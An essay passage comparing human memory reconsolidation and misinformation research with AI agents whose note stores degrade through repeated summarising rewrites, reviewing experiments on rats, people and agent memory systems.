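# Does Using a Memory Distort It? Human Reconsolidation and Agents That Rewrite Their Notes

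## What it means for a memory or a note to be distorted by use

Recalling an event can change how a person remembers it later. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about how this happens, how often, and whether the change usually does harm. A similar question arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task by itself, taking actions and reading the results. Many of these agents keep notes, and some rewrite them as they go.

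Suppose an agent answers messages for a furniture shop, and its notes on one customer include the line "Prefers email for now; on night shifts until spring and asleep in the day." Each time she writes, the agent loads the line, tidies the wording and overwrites the old version. After a few messages the line reads "Prefers email, works nights." After twenty it reads "Email only." She has told the shop nothing new, and no single edit looks like a mistake. But in summer, when she is back on day shifts and a delivery van is waiting outside her door, the agent emails her instead of calling, because the note no longer includes the reason for her preference or when it would end.

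We can easily trace the error to the edits here because we can see every version of the note. Usually an observer has only the latest version of a note, or the latest telling of a memory, and has to work out where an error came from.

### How people remember

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (learning something), storage (keeping it over time) and retrieval (bringing it back to mind). Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a textbook module, gives the example of meeting someone called Lyn Goff at a party. You connect the name with the face, keep the connection for a week, and then use the face as a cue to recall the name.

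A trace, or engram, is whatever the brain physically stores of a past event. In a definition that appears in *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, the psychologist Morris Moscovitch treats the trace as a physical condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a memory. According to the review *Engram neurons*, retrieval succeeds to the extent that the cues match those present at encoding. Someone who cannot recall a name may therefore still have an intact trace of it, so one bad answer is poor evidence of a damaged memory.

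When people retrieve a memory, they rebuild the event from the trace and what they now believe, rather than playing back a recording. In Noba's example, a witness to a bar fight remembers that one of the men had earlier held the door for him, and this affects his account of who pushed first. Errors can also arise much earlier. People who read that a karate champion "hit" a cinder block tended to remember later that he "broke" it, which the module attributes to an inference they made while reading. The module adds that the stage at which an error arose is often hard to identify, because the stages depend on one another.

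A new memory trace is fragile until consolidation stabilises it. The review *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* distinguishes synaptic consolidation, the molecular and structural changes at individual synapses and neurons, from systems consolidation, in which the brain reorganises storage across several regions. Systems consolidation is disputed. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) examine the premises behind the standard models in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* and reject each one.

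### How agents remember

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In ordinary use, it learns nothing lasting from one exchange to the next and can work only from its input, which has a maximum length called the context window. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call these models "stateless" for this reason in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Once a task outgrows the window or a new session begins, the earlier text is unavailable to the model unless something puts it back.

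An agent that works for weeks depends on a note store, which is text it saves outside the model and reads again later. For an agent, retrieval means loading a stored note into the context window. Lam and colleagues cite MemGPT as an early system of this kind. It treated the window like a computer's working memory and the store like its disk, and moved text between them as the task required.

The store may hold raw episodes, which are unsummarised records of what the agent saw and did. These pile up quickly, so many systems keep short notes as well or instead. The wording of these notes matters a great deal because, as Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, the model that reads a note later never sees the conversation behind it and cannot ask the writer what was meant.

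Reading a note does not alter it, because loading the note only copies its text. Lam and colleagues list retrieving an item and updating one as separate actions an agent can take on its memory, and the stored file changes only if the agent also writes to it. The shop's agent writes on every visit because it has just read, so its edits are read-triggered updates, meaning changes to the store that are set off by reading it. Most agents today probably don't work this way, since existing systems mainly update memory when new information arrives, according to *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

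### Two meanings of "consolidation"

People who write about AI agents have borrowed the word "consolidation" from neuroscience, but they use it for a different process. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines it as turning "newly acquired short-term traces" into general long-term knowledge. That definition could also describe the brain, but the operations the survey then describes are edits to stored memories. In one system, a model compares each new memory with the most similar stored ones and decides whether to merge them.

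*Use and Disuse* (2026) prints the instructions given to an agent that rewrites its notes. The model must describe what it did and what resulted. If a narrative has already been through this process, the model must retell it "one grain coarser", first dropping the steps and then folding the outcomes into the undertaking they served. Later rounds may merge or revise whatever the agent has extracted as knowledge, but may not shorten it. Loss of detail is therefore intended in the narrative but counts as a fault in the knowledge.

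"Note consolidation" is a safer name for this rewriting of past records into shorter summaries or lessons, because it differs from consolidation in the brain. Brain consolidation makes a fragile trace last, whereas a saved file lasts anyway. Note consolidation saves space and may bring out a general lesson. The brain's success at consolidation is therefore no reason to expect a model to summarise well. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the human process, then tests note consolidation and describes each round of it as a "lossy rewrite".

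### Distortion through use is a claim about cause

To say that use distorted a memory or a note is to say that consulting it made it worse than it would otherwise have been. The comparison is with an identical item left alone for the same length of time. In symbols, with *E* for an item's error after time *t*:

*D*(*t*) = *E*(consulted, *t*) − *E*(left alone, *t*)

Use has distorted an item if *D* is greater than zero. If *D* is zero, the error came from something else, and if *D* is negative, use protected the item. An item can get steadily worse over a month of heavy use while *D* stays negative, because it would have got even worse if it had not been used.

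Measuring the error requires a fixed standard, and for notes there are at least two candidates: what the customer said and what is true of her now. A note can match what she said exactly and still be useless because her situation has changed. The first standard is better for measuring distortion through use, because a note can become outdated even if the agent never uses it.

An error in an old note is weak evidence that use distorted the note, even if an agent has read it many times, because the error could have arisen in at least three other ways.

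A note that seems distorted by use may have been wrong when it was first written. Panthi and colleagues gave language models pairs of statements that differed only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and had them write each one down as a note. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model recorded both statements in the plain form, "The user works at Corvida", dropping the hint in "am working" that the job might be temporary. The reverse never happened. Three released memory systems, mem0, Graphiti and Letta, showed the same loss; in mem0, with one model writing the notes, it affected 49 of 128 such statements. The lost hint can affect how a model acts on the note, though not for every model. One model acted without checking on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes, while several others showed a smaller gap, none, or the opposite. Someone who opened the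 Corvida note after six months and forty readings could easily blame repeated use for the missing hint, even though it was lost when the note was first written.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found a similar loss with hedged remarks. When given a hedged report that a user had become an administrator, mem0 and another product, LangMem, recorded it as fact every time, while a store that kept each remark verbatim never did.

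A note can also go out of date without being altered. In one of Kwon's tests, a user called Alice really had been an administrator but lost that status in a session the agent never saw. The stored note still recorded her promotion, with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The test was small, at 16 requests per condition, but there is little doubt that the outdated note caused the errors.

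Finally, new information may have changed the note. When the session did include Alice's loss of status, both products corrected the record and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. That improved the note, but a false or misread message could spoil one in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also studied rewrites prompted by incoming information. They held the agent's past records fixed and found that feeding them to the model in batches, with a rewrite after each, left a less useful memory than summarising them all in one pass. This is good evidence that repeated rewriting does harm. But each rewrite was a response to more records, so the experiments don't show whether consulting a note also does harm.

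### Leaving one copy alone

This problem is easy to solve for notes. Someone at the shop could copy the customer's line on the first day, keep the copy where the agent won't find it, and after twenty visits compare both versions with what the customer said. A second copy, which the agent can read but not save, would show whether reading or saving caused the damage. Saving is the likelier cause, since reading a file doesn't normally change its contents. The untouched copy will still match the original, so any loss in the working version that the customer's later messages don't explain comes from the agent's handling.

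Researchers cannot copy a human memory, and a memory changes even when it is not used. They therefore randomly assign people to recall or not to recall, or compare matched items within one person's memory. They often find the opposite of distortion. MacLeod, Reynolds and Lehmann (2018), in *The mitigating effect of repeated memory reactivations on forgetting*, showed people 26 pictures and tested them after an hour, 9 days or 28 days. In the interval, some participants wrote detailed descriptions of the pictures from memory three times, and a control group did nothing.

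Among people who wrote the descriptions, those tested after an hour recalled an average of 0.08 pictures they had never seen, and those tested after 28 days recalled 2.5. The controls, who wrote no descriptions, went from 0.08 to 3.0 over the same period, so the increase does not by itself show that retelling distorts memory. At 28 days the describers also remembered about 59% more of the real pictures than the controls did. They reported more false details within pictures (2.0 against 1.16), but the difference was not statistically reliable and the groups were small, with about 14 people each. The sign of *D* can therefore depend on which error one counts.

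In an experiment reported in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion* (Bridge and Paller, 2012), twelve people learned where 180 objects belonged on a screen. The next day they placed 120 of the objects from memory, saw 30 without placing them, and did not see the other 30. Bridge and Paller had matched the sets for accuracy beforehand. On the third day people placed all the objects, and they were more accurate with those they had placed the day before than with those they had not seen. Recall had helped by that measure, yet 69% of the objects placed on the second day ended up closer to where people had put them that day than to their true positions.

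There is no figure comparable to the 69% for the objects left alone, because they had no second-day position to measure against. A memory that was already a few centimetres off would also produce two similar wrong answers, whether or not giving the first one changed the memory. Retrieval may have shifted these memories towards the mistaken answers, but showing that would require a better comparison.

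### Three human effects

Research on human memory suggests three main ways that using a memory might distort it. Reconsolidation is the proposed process by which a recalled memory becomes labile, meaning temporarily open to change or loss, and must be stored again. In the misinformation effect, people's memory of an event gets worse after they are exposed to false information about it. In retrieval-induced distortion, later recall shifts away from the original event and towards what the person recalled earlier, including any errors.

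Some of them fit the definition better than others. A false report can mislead someone who has not thought about the event since it happened, so the misinformation effect counts as distortion through use only if recalling the event first makes the person easier to mislead. Reconsolidation, if it occurs, would open a memory to change, but the change could be for better or worse, and MacLeod and colleagues credit it with making memories stronger. Retrieval-induced distortion looks most like what happened to the shop's note, where each new version started from the last one and the customer's own words were no longer there to check it against.

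## Reconsolidation: does recall make a stored memory changeable?

Reconsolidation is the boldest of the three ideas because it concerns the stored memory itself, as well as what a person later reports. Neuroscientists have tested it mostly on frightened rats, using drugs and electric shocks that researchers can seldom ethically use on people. Experiments on people usually rely on new learning instead, and their results have been much harder to repeat.

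### From recall to renewed storage

The process starts when a reminder brings a consolidated memory back to mind. Under the right conditions, neurons then break down some of their proteins, and the memory trace becomes labile, or changeable. Over the next several hours, the neurons make new proteins that stabilise it again. Strictly speaking, only this last step is reconsolidation, though researchers often use the word for the whole sequence.

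Until the memory settles again, a drug that blocks protein synthesis can weaken it and new learning can alter it, according to Sinclair and Barense (2019) in *Prediction Error and Memory Reactivation*. If nothing interferes, the memory settles, sometimes stronger than before.

Researchers call this period the reconsolidation window. It includes delays of 10 to 60 minutes after recall but not a delay of 6 hours, according to Tay, Flavell and colleagues (2019), in *Postretrieval relearning strengthens hippocampal memories via destabilization and reconsolidation*. Researchers often choose 6 hours for the late comparison, so the window may well close earlier.

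### Rats that lost a fear after a reminder

Misanin, Miller and Lewis ran the first experiment of this kind in 1968. Reichelt and Lee (2013) describe it in *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*. Rats heard a burst of white noise and received a shock to the feet. Some then received an electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain that causes a seizure. The seizure disrupted the memory if it came straight after the noise and footshock, but not if it came a day later, as the standard theory of consolidation predicts. But when the rats heard the noise again on the second day, just before the seizure, the memory was disrupted, so the reminder seemed to have made it as vulnerable as a new memory.

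The experimenters judged the thirsty rats' fear by how readily the rats drank. Another group tried to replicate the result within months and failed, as Elahi, Hong and Ploski recount in *Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation of Cued and Contextual Pavlovian Threat Memory* (2020). Later attempts had mixed success, and interest faded for about three decades.

It returned with Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a footshock. Either 1 or 14 days later, they played the tone without the shock and infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learned fear. On later tests, these rats froze far less when they heard the tone. The comparison groups kept their fear:

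| Reminder | Infusion into the amygdala | Fear of the tone at a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Tone without shock | Anisomycin straight afterwards | Greatly reduced |
| Tone without shock | Saline straight afterwards | Intact |
| None | Anisomycin | Intact |
| Tone without shock | Anisomycin six hours later | Intact |

Rats given anisomycin without a reminder kept their fear, so the drug had not simply poisoned the amygdala. Rats given the reminder and saline also stayed afraid, so one harmless tone had not taught them that they were safe. Rats infused with anisomycin six hours after the reminder kept their fear too, so the vulnerability must be temporary. Recall alone did no visible damage to the memory, and the rats lost their fear only when the reminder was combined with a drug they would not encounter in ordinary life.

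A later experiment suggests that recalling a memory and making it labile are separate steps. Reichelt and Lee report that ifenprodil, which blocks receptors containing a component called GluN2B, protected a fear memory from anisomycin when infused into the amygdala. According to *Examining memory reconsolidation as a mechanism of nitrous oxide's antidepressant action* (2025), retrieving a memory, destabilising it and stabilising it again each depend on a different type of receptor, with the GluN2B type needed for destabilising. An animal could therefore recall something normally while its trace stayed stable.

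### How far the animal result extends

Reichelt and Lee list reports of reconsolidation in nematodes, honeybees, crabs, chicks, sheep and several other animals, but some laboratories have found the effect very hard to produce.

Elahi and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone, played it again the next day, and induced a seizure immediately, 30 minutes or an hour afterwards. None of the seizures reduced the rats' freezing the following day. The result was the same when they shortened the tone to bring the procedure closer to Misanin's, and when they tested fear of the box instead of the tone. Elahi and colleagues do not doubt that reconsolidation exists. Their laboratory has had consistent success infusing anisomycin directly into the brains of mice and rats, but it has failed to disrupt fear of a tone with several drugs given to the whole body.

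*Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021) reports the most careful set of failed attempts to weaken fear memories with drugs after recall. The researchers registered their plans in advance and tested four drugs, including anisomycin, in seven experiments. Earlier researchers had used all four with apparent success, but none weakened the rats' fear in these experiments. In a pooled analysis, the data were about ten times as likely if the drugs had no such effect as if they had one.

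However, Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body, and they accept that infusing them into the amygdala might have worked. They also checked whether the drugs were active at all. In one check, cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis, should have weakened a new fear when given straight after training, but it left the rats more afraid. In a smaller test, the same drug did impair the rats' memory that the tone had become safe. So the drug affected memory, but it is hard to be sure that it blocked the right process in the right place.

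*Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* (2022) reports a similar failure in another species. Neither anisomycin nor the blood-pressure drug propranolol reduced fear. When Luyten and colleagues began, they knew of no published failure with tone fear in rodents, but other researchers privately told them of several. So the published record probably makes the effect look more reliable than it is.

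Only a fairly narrow part of the animal evidence is secure. Blocking protein synthesis in the amygdala soon after a reminder can weaken a rat's learned fear, and the control groups make it unlikely that a general effect of the drug explains this. Induced seizures and whole-body injections have this effect in some laboratories but not in others, and nobody has established why.

It is also less clear that reconsolidation is how new information gets into an old memory. Tay and colleagues did find support for this idea in rats that had learned a weak fear of a box. They briefly put the rats back in the box without a shock and, after a delay, gave them a second shock there. The fear grew stronger when the second shock fell within the reconsolidation window, and the strengthening depended on protein breakdown in the hippocampus, the step that is supposed to make a memory changeable.

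*Linking New Information to a Reactivated Memory Requires Consolidation and Not Reconsolidation Mechanisms* (2005) reaches a different conclusion. Rats that had learned to avoid a chamber received a reminder in a second setting and came to associate that setting with the shock too. Injecting anisomycin after the reminder disrupted both the old memory and the new association. In the second setting, treated rats entered the shock chamber after about 73 seconds, compared with 354 for untreated rats. However, forming the new association depended on consolidation, the process that stores any new memory. An animal may therefore store new information as a separate memory linked to the old one, without rewriting the old one.

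### What might make a recalled memory unstable

People regularly recall names, routes and passwords without losing them, so recall can't always put a memory at risk. The leading proposal is that a memory becomes changeable only if the reminder produces a prediction error, a mismatch between what the reminder leads one to expect and what then happens. For example, a rat hears the tone and expects a shock, but none comes. If the shock did come, the reminder would be complete and the memory would need no correction.

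Sinclair and Barense tested this in people with 18 short videos of events such as a baseball batter hitting a home run. The next day, as a reminder, participants saw half of the videos again in full and the other half only until just before the expected outcome, with the batter in mid-swing. They then watched a new set of similar videos. When they later described the original videos, they mixed in more details from the new set for videos whose reminder had been interrupted. The videos that people found most surprising when interrupted also had the most errors. A control group that saw the new videos before the reminders made fewer of these errors, and interrupting the reminder made no difference in that group. This is good evidence that surprise at recall can affect later errors, because the same people saw both kinds of reminder.

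The size of the mismatch also seems to matter. *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* (2026) gives the usual reasoning. Very weak retrieval may leave the memory stable, while a long absence of the expected outcome may lead to extinction, in which the animal learns that the signal is now safe. A limited mismatch falls between these cases. The memory's age and strength may matter too, since Luyten and colleagues cite several studies in which old or strong memories were harder to disrupt.

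Gershman and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation for why the mismatch should be limited. They suggest that the brain sorts events by their hidden causes. When something happens, it estimates whether an old cause is at work again or a new one has appeared:

P(old cause | new event) ∝ P(new event | old cause) × P(old cause)

An old cause is a likely explanation if it would often produce an event like this one and was already likely to be active. If the old cause is the more likely explanation, the brain revises the old memory. Otherwise, it attributes the event to a new cause and starts a new memory, leaving the old one unchanged.

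Suppose a rat has learned that a tone brings a shock. A single tone without a shock could easily be an exception to the old pattern, so the rat may revise what it expects from that pattern. Twenty such tones in a row look like a different situation, so the rat learns that the tone is safe for now, and the old fear can return when circumstances change. On this account, an old memory changes when the surprise is small but not when it is large.

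A brain-scanning result fits that idea better than the simpler rule that more surprise means more change. Simon, Nadel and Gómez (2020), in *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation*, describe an earlier experiment in which people learned two lists of objects on different days. Participants were more likely to assign a new object to the old list if a brain area linked to prediction error had been less active when they saw the object. The researchers interpreted the lower activity as a sign of a smaller mismatch. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025) gives more support to the simpler rule. It treats some prediction error as essential for making memories unstable, and cites work in which several prediction errors weakened a fear more than a single one did.

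These conditions may all be real, but they make the theory difficult to test. In human experiments, researchers cannot check whether a trace has become labile. If an experiment fails, a supporter can always say that the reminder was too weak, too long, too familiar or too surprising. Luyten and colleagues closely followed published procedures and played a tone without its usual shock, which should have caused a prediction error, but they could not rule out that the memory had stayed stable. A proposed condition helps to test the theory only if researchers commit to it before they see the results.

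### A typing task that would not replicate

For years, one of the most widely cited demonstrations in people was a typing experiment by Walker and colleagues (2003). On the first day, participants practised a five-digit sequence, such as 41342, by tapping it repeatedly on a keyboard. On the second day, one group of 16 briefly practised it again as a reminder and then learned a new sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence was about 57% lower than it had been during the reminder, although their speed had hardly changed. People who learned the new sequence without a reminder improved on the old one, and so did people who had the reminder but no new sequence. As in the rats, impairing the memory seemed to require both a reminder and interference.

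In *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) tried four times to reproduce the drop, with 16 new people each time. They used their own software in the first attempt and the original researchers' software in the second, and made the task harder in the other two. Across all 64 people, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average and speed rose by about 4%. None of the four experiments showed a statistically significant decline.

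Failing to find an effect can be weak evidence that none exists, so they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The accuracy results from the four replications were 5.7 times as likely if the reminder did no harm as if it did some, and the speed results were 36 times as likely. When they added an estimate of Walker's original result, the figure for accuracy fell to about 2, which is weak evidence. The 16 people in Walker's study whose accuracy collapsed are still some evidence of harm, even though the 64 in the replications showed no such collapse. But an effect anywhere near 57% now looks very unlikely.

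Hardwicke and colleagues ran three further experiments with 48 people, using ten-item sequences that resembled phone numbers or passwords. Everyone practised one sequence until they could recall it five times in a row. On the second day, some recalled and restudied it before learning a new one, while others went straight to the new one. A day later, those who had recalled the old sequence scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the others scored 0.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what reconsolidation predicts.

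Hardwicke and colleagues read this as a sign that retrieval may have helped preserve the memory. That is plausible, since practice recalling something often strengthens it. But their reminder also let people look at the old sequence twice more, and that extra study could explain the whole advantage. The result counts against the idea that a reminder leaves a memory highly vulnerable to interference, but it can't show that recall alone protected the memory.

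Walker and Stickgold responded that a recalled memory stays stable under some circumstances, called boundary conditions, and that these may explain a failed replication. Hardwicke and Shanks answered that anyone who proposes such conditions needs to test them. This seems right, particularly for the condition with the most support, a lack of prediction error (surprise) during recall. Hardwicke and colleagues had already considered whether their reminder lacked prediction error. It probably did, because people just typed the whole sequence again. But Walker's participants did the same, so if a memory needs prediction error to become changeable, the original experiment should have failed too. Other researchers have also reported effects in animals and people after complete reminders, which contained no surprise.

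Later experiments with similar typing tasks give Walker's result little support, although the researchers who ran them interpreted them as evidence for reconsolidation. According to Hardwicke and colleagues, the expected drop was missing in most conditions. Where it did appear, it was modest and people recovered within the test session, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent change to the trace. FORRT's *Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only the replication by Hardwicke and colleagues, which the atlas marks as failed.

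### The objects in the blue basket

Hupbach and colleagues (2007) looked for a different kind of change. Their participants learned a set of 20 objects that an experimenter had placed in a distinctive blue basket. Two days later, some received a reminder of that session, and everyone learned a second set. After another two days, the reminded group tended to include objects from the second set when recalling the first. They rarely made the opposite mistake.

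*Controlling unwanted memories* (2025) presents this result as a sign that new information had entered the original memory. Several details fit that reading. Sinclair and Barense note that the errors appeared only after a delay, as expected if the brain needs time to store the altered memory. An empty basket in the original room worked as a reminder, but people made fewer errors when they were shown the objects themselves, much as the prediction-error theory would suggest.

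A simpler explanation needs no labile trace. The reminder may bring back the mental setting of the first session while the person learns the second set, so that the new objects become linked to both sessions. When the person later tries to recall the first set, some objects from the second come to mind as well. Computer models based on this idea reproduce these errors, and also reproduce the absence of the reverse error, in which objects from the first set are recalled as part of the second. However, a later experiment counts against this explanation, because it varied the setting in which people took the final test and found no effect on their errors.

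Simon and colleagues ran a computer version of the task and told 67 students to remember only some of the objects in the second set. Students who had a reminder wrongly assigned objects to the first list equally often whether they had tried to learn them or had merely seen them. But students who had no reminder also assigned many of the merely seen objects to the first list. On the standard theory, a memory that hasn't been reactivated should be stable and closed to new material. Either something other than the planned reminder had reactivated the students' memory of the first list, or people can make this mistake without reconsolidation.

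A person who puts a spoon in the wrong list may still remember every object in the right one. Confusing when the spoon appeared is a real memory error, but it doesn't show that the trace of the first session has changed.

### Attempts to weaken human fear

Schiller and colleagues (2010) tried to weaken a learned fear with a reminder and extinction instead of the drug Nader and colleagues had used. Extinction usually reduces fear only for a time. Participants saw a signal they had learned to associate with a shock. Ten minutes later, the researchers began extinction by presenting the signal repeatedly without the shock. Fear, measured by how much participants' skin sweated, returned less than it did after ordinary extinction. *How Fear Memory is Updated* cites evidence that the benefit can last at least a year, and that waiting six hours between the reminder and extinction does not produce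 it. The proposed explanation is that extinction within the reconsolidation window changes the old fear memory rather than only adding a competing one.

Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated the key conditions in a preregistered study and found no lasting benefit from the reminder. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026), only a minority of later studies have reproduced the effect. Small samples can't explain all the failures to reproduce it, because fear returned with or without the reminder even in a study of 244 people.

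The medical results are mixed as well. *Mapping memory at scale* (2026) reports that propranolol, given around the time of a reminder, has produced encouraging results in healthy volunteers but inconsistent ones in trials of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. A reminder followed by extinction reduced craving among people who had stopped using heroin, but *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* points out that the researchers measured craving in response to cues and did not verify relapse. Even the successes have limited bearing on distortion, because people in the fear experiments that Hardwicke and colleagues discuss could still say which signal went with the shock. At most, the treatment had changed how they reacted to the signal.

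The human experiments closest to the original animal work used medical procedures instead of new learning. Sinclair and Barense cite studies in which electroconvulsive shock or deep sedation, given soon after a reminder, disrupted people's memory of an upsetting story told in slides. These results deserve more weight than the typing experiment, though they too involve an intervention that almost never follows ordinary recall.

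Tay and colleagues also found a sign of the window in people, but in their study the memory improved. Students saw 40 objects, each paired with a scene, and two days later tried to recall the objects from the scenes. Those who studied the pairs again ten minutes after recalling them showed a memory boost that did not appear when the gap was six hours. To leave room for improvement, the researchers excluded anyone who had scored above 32 on the first day. But they based that cut-off on the main group's average gain of 7.4 pairs, so they can't have set it before seeing the data.

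The secure findings in people are about behaviour. In some experiments, a reminder of an earlier event makes people more likely to mix a later event into their memory of it. In others, recalling something and then studying it more strengthens the memory. Sinclair and Barense acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that human cells go through the process seen in rats. The most careful tests have not supported the claim that ordinary new learning can overwrite a recalled memory.

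### Damaged, or only out of reach?

Even when a reminder and a drug remove a rat's fear, its behaviour doesn't show what happened to the memory trace. The drug may have damaged the trace, which psychologists call a storage failure, or the trace may have survived but become harder to reach, which is a retrieval failure. Hardwicke and colleagues complain that reconsolidation researchers often overlook the second explanation.

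One way to investigate is to see whether the memory comes back. Reichelt and Lee cite an experiment in which the fear did not return with time, a change of setting or further stress. Hardwicke and colleagues cite three animal studies in which the lost memory did recover. Neither outcome is decisive. A cue that nobody has tried might still bring back a memory that seems lost, and a memory that returns may be partly new, as Schneider, Tyler and Jinich suggested in *Recovery From Retrograde Amnesia* (1974). They caused amnesia in rats with electroconvulsive shock and found that the memory came back over repeated tests, but not when they altered the tests so that the rats could learn less from them.

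Ryan and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of finding the right cue by activating the memory cells directly. They labelled the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box, and then blocked protein synthesis. The mice later showed little fear in the box, but they froze when the researchers activated the labelled cells with light. The cells lacked the stronger synapses that normally follow learning but had kept their pattern of connections with one another.

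The choice between damage and inaccessibility looks too simple, because the drug physically affected the cells but enough of the memory survived to make a mouse freeze. A rat's calm behaviour after anisomycin is therefore not enough to conclude that the drug erased its fear. There is a similar dispute about extinction. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024), some studies suggest that extinction reverses the changes made by fear learning, while others suggest that it adds a second memory that suppresses the first.

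The drug experiments on animals mostly measure memory loss, so they give little reason to think that recall adds false details to a memory. Damaging a trace and blocking access to it both weaken a memory. Someone with a weakened memory may say they don't remember, whereas someone with a distorted memory gives a wrong answer, often confidently. Testing whether recall leads to distortion requires experiments in which people recall an event and then hear something untrue about it.

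## The misinformation effect and how recall changes it

Most experiments on false information have three stages. People first watch an event, usually in slides or on film. They then read or hear an account of it, which for some of them contains a false detail. Finally, everyone takes a memory test on the event. Researchers measure the misinformation effect as how much less accurate people who received the false detail are than people who did not. To find out whether recalling an event makes people easier to mislead about it, researchers add a recall test between the event and the later account.

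The false information can be as slight as the choice of a verb. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, describe a 1974 experiment in which people watched films of car accidents and then estimated the cars' speed. The researchers asked some people how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked others the same question with "smashed into" instead. A week later, the people who had heard "smashed into" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there had been none.

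### A stop sign remembered as a yield sign

The classic demonstration is Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, which showed 195 students 30 slides of a red Datsun stopping at a junction, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions. One asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign, or, in a second version, at the yield sign. For 100 of the students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair.

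Students chose the correct slide 75% of the time when their question had named the right sign and 41% of the time when it had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so forgetting alone is unlikely to explain the 41%, and the question probably steered some people towards the wrong slide. But the 34-point gap overstates the harm, because naming the right sign probably helped the other group. In a further experiment, Loftus and colleagues compared false statements about objects, such as a shovel in place of a pair of skis, with no statement. Accuracy was 55% with the false statement and 71% without it.

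The timing of the false question mattered too. In an experiment with 648 students, 46% of misled students chose the right sign when the question came straight after the slides, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a memory is easier to alter once it has weakened. However, the later question was also fresher in students' minds during the test, and the experiment could not separate these two explanations. Students misled just before the test were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

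The students might never have noticed the sign and so had no memory to distort. To check this, Loftus and colleagues asked another group to fill in a diagram of the junction straight after the slides. When the diagram included the car, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew the correct sign. So at least half had noticed the sign, though some of the others may not have.

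Students might also have remembered the right sign and gone along with the questionnaire to please the experimenter. In a separate experiment, Loftus and colleagues explained the purpose of the study at the end and asked students which sign they had seen and which one, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only 12% got both answers right. Guessing among the six possible combinations of answers would have produced about 17%. This suggests that few were knowingly giving a wrong answer, although 17 people is a small group and some may have wanted to stay consistent with the slide they had just picked.

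A recent replication suggests that playing along explains part of the effect. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the experiment online, with an accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the right sign less often than controls. The researchers then offered four answers instead of two and had participants bet points according to their confidence, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. With these changes, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

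The effect is almost certainly real. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a preprint, combines 480 studies with a total of 59,079 participants. On average, misled people scored 0.735 standard deviations below controls, which would put a typical misled person below about three-quarters of the control group. But the size of the effect varied so much between studies that "the misinformation effect" may be several related effects.

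### Three explanations for the wrong answer

Someone who saw a stop sign but reports a yield sign may have lost the original detail because the false one overwrote it in the memory trace. Another possibility is coexistence, in which both details remain in memory and compete, and the false one is reported because it is stronger or blocks access to the true one. A third is source confusion, in which the person remembers the yield sign, and perhaps the stop sign as well, but mistakenly thinks the yield sign came from the slides instead of the questionnaire.

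Misinformation may overwrite the original memory or coexist with it, and only overwriting requires a change to the original trace. Loftus and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from their data which had happened. As with the rats that seemed to lose a fear, an untried cue might still bring the original memory back.

A simpler possibility, which involves no memory error, is that people who have forgotten the sign sensibly accept a later account of it. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* (Ost, Blank and colleagues, 2013) treats such acceptance and source confusion as the two main explanations for why people endorse false details.

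### Taking the false answer off the test

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued that the standard test cannot show damage to memory, because it offers the false detail as an answer. Suppose two groups of 100 people see a man with a hammer, and one group later reads that he had a screwdriver. At the test, everyone must choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. If 40 people in each group still remember the hammer at that point, reading about the screwdriver has damaged nobody's memory.

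In the control group, the 40 people who remember the hammer choose it, and so do half of the 60 who guess, so 70 answer correctly. In the misled group, 40 people also remember the hammer and choose it. But of the 60 who have forgotten it, perhaps 30 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose that. The other 30 guess, and 15 of them choose the hammer, so 55 people answer correctly. The misled group therefore scores lower, even though both groups remember the hammer equally well.

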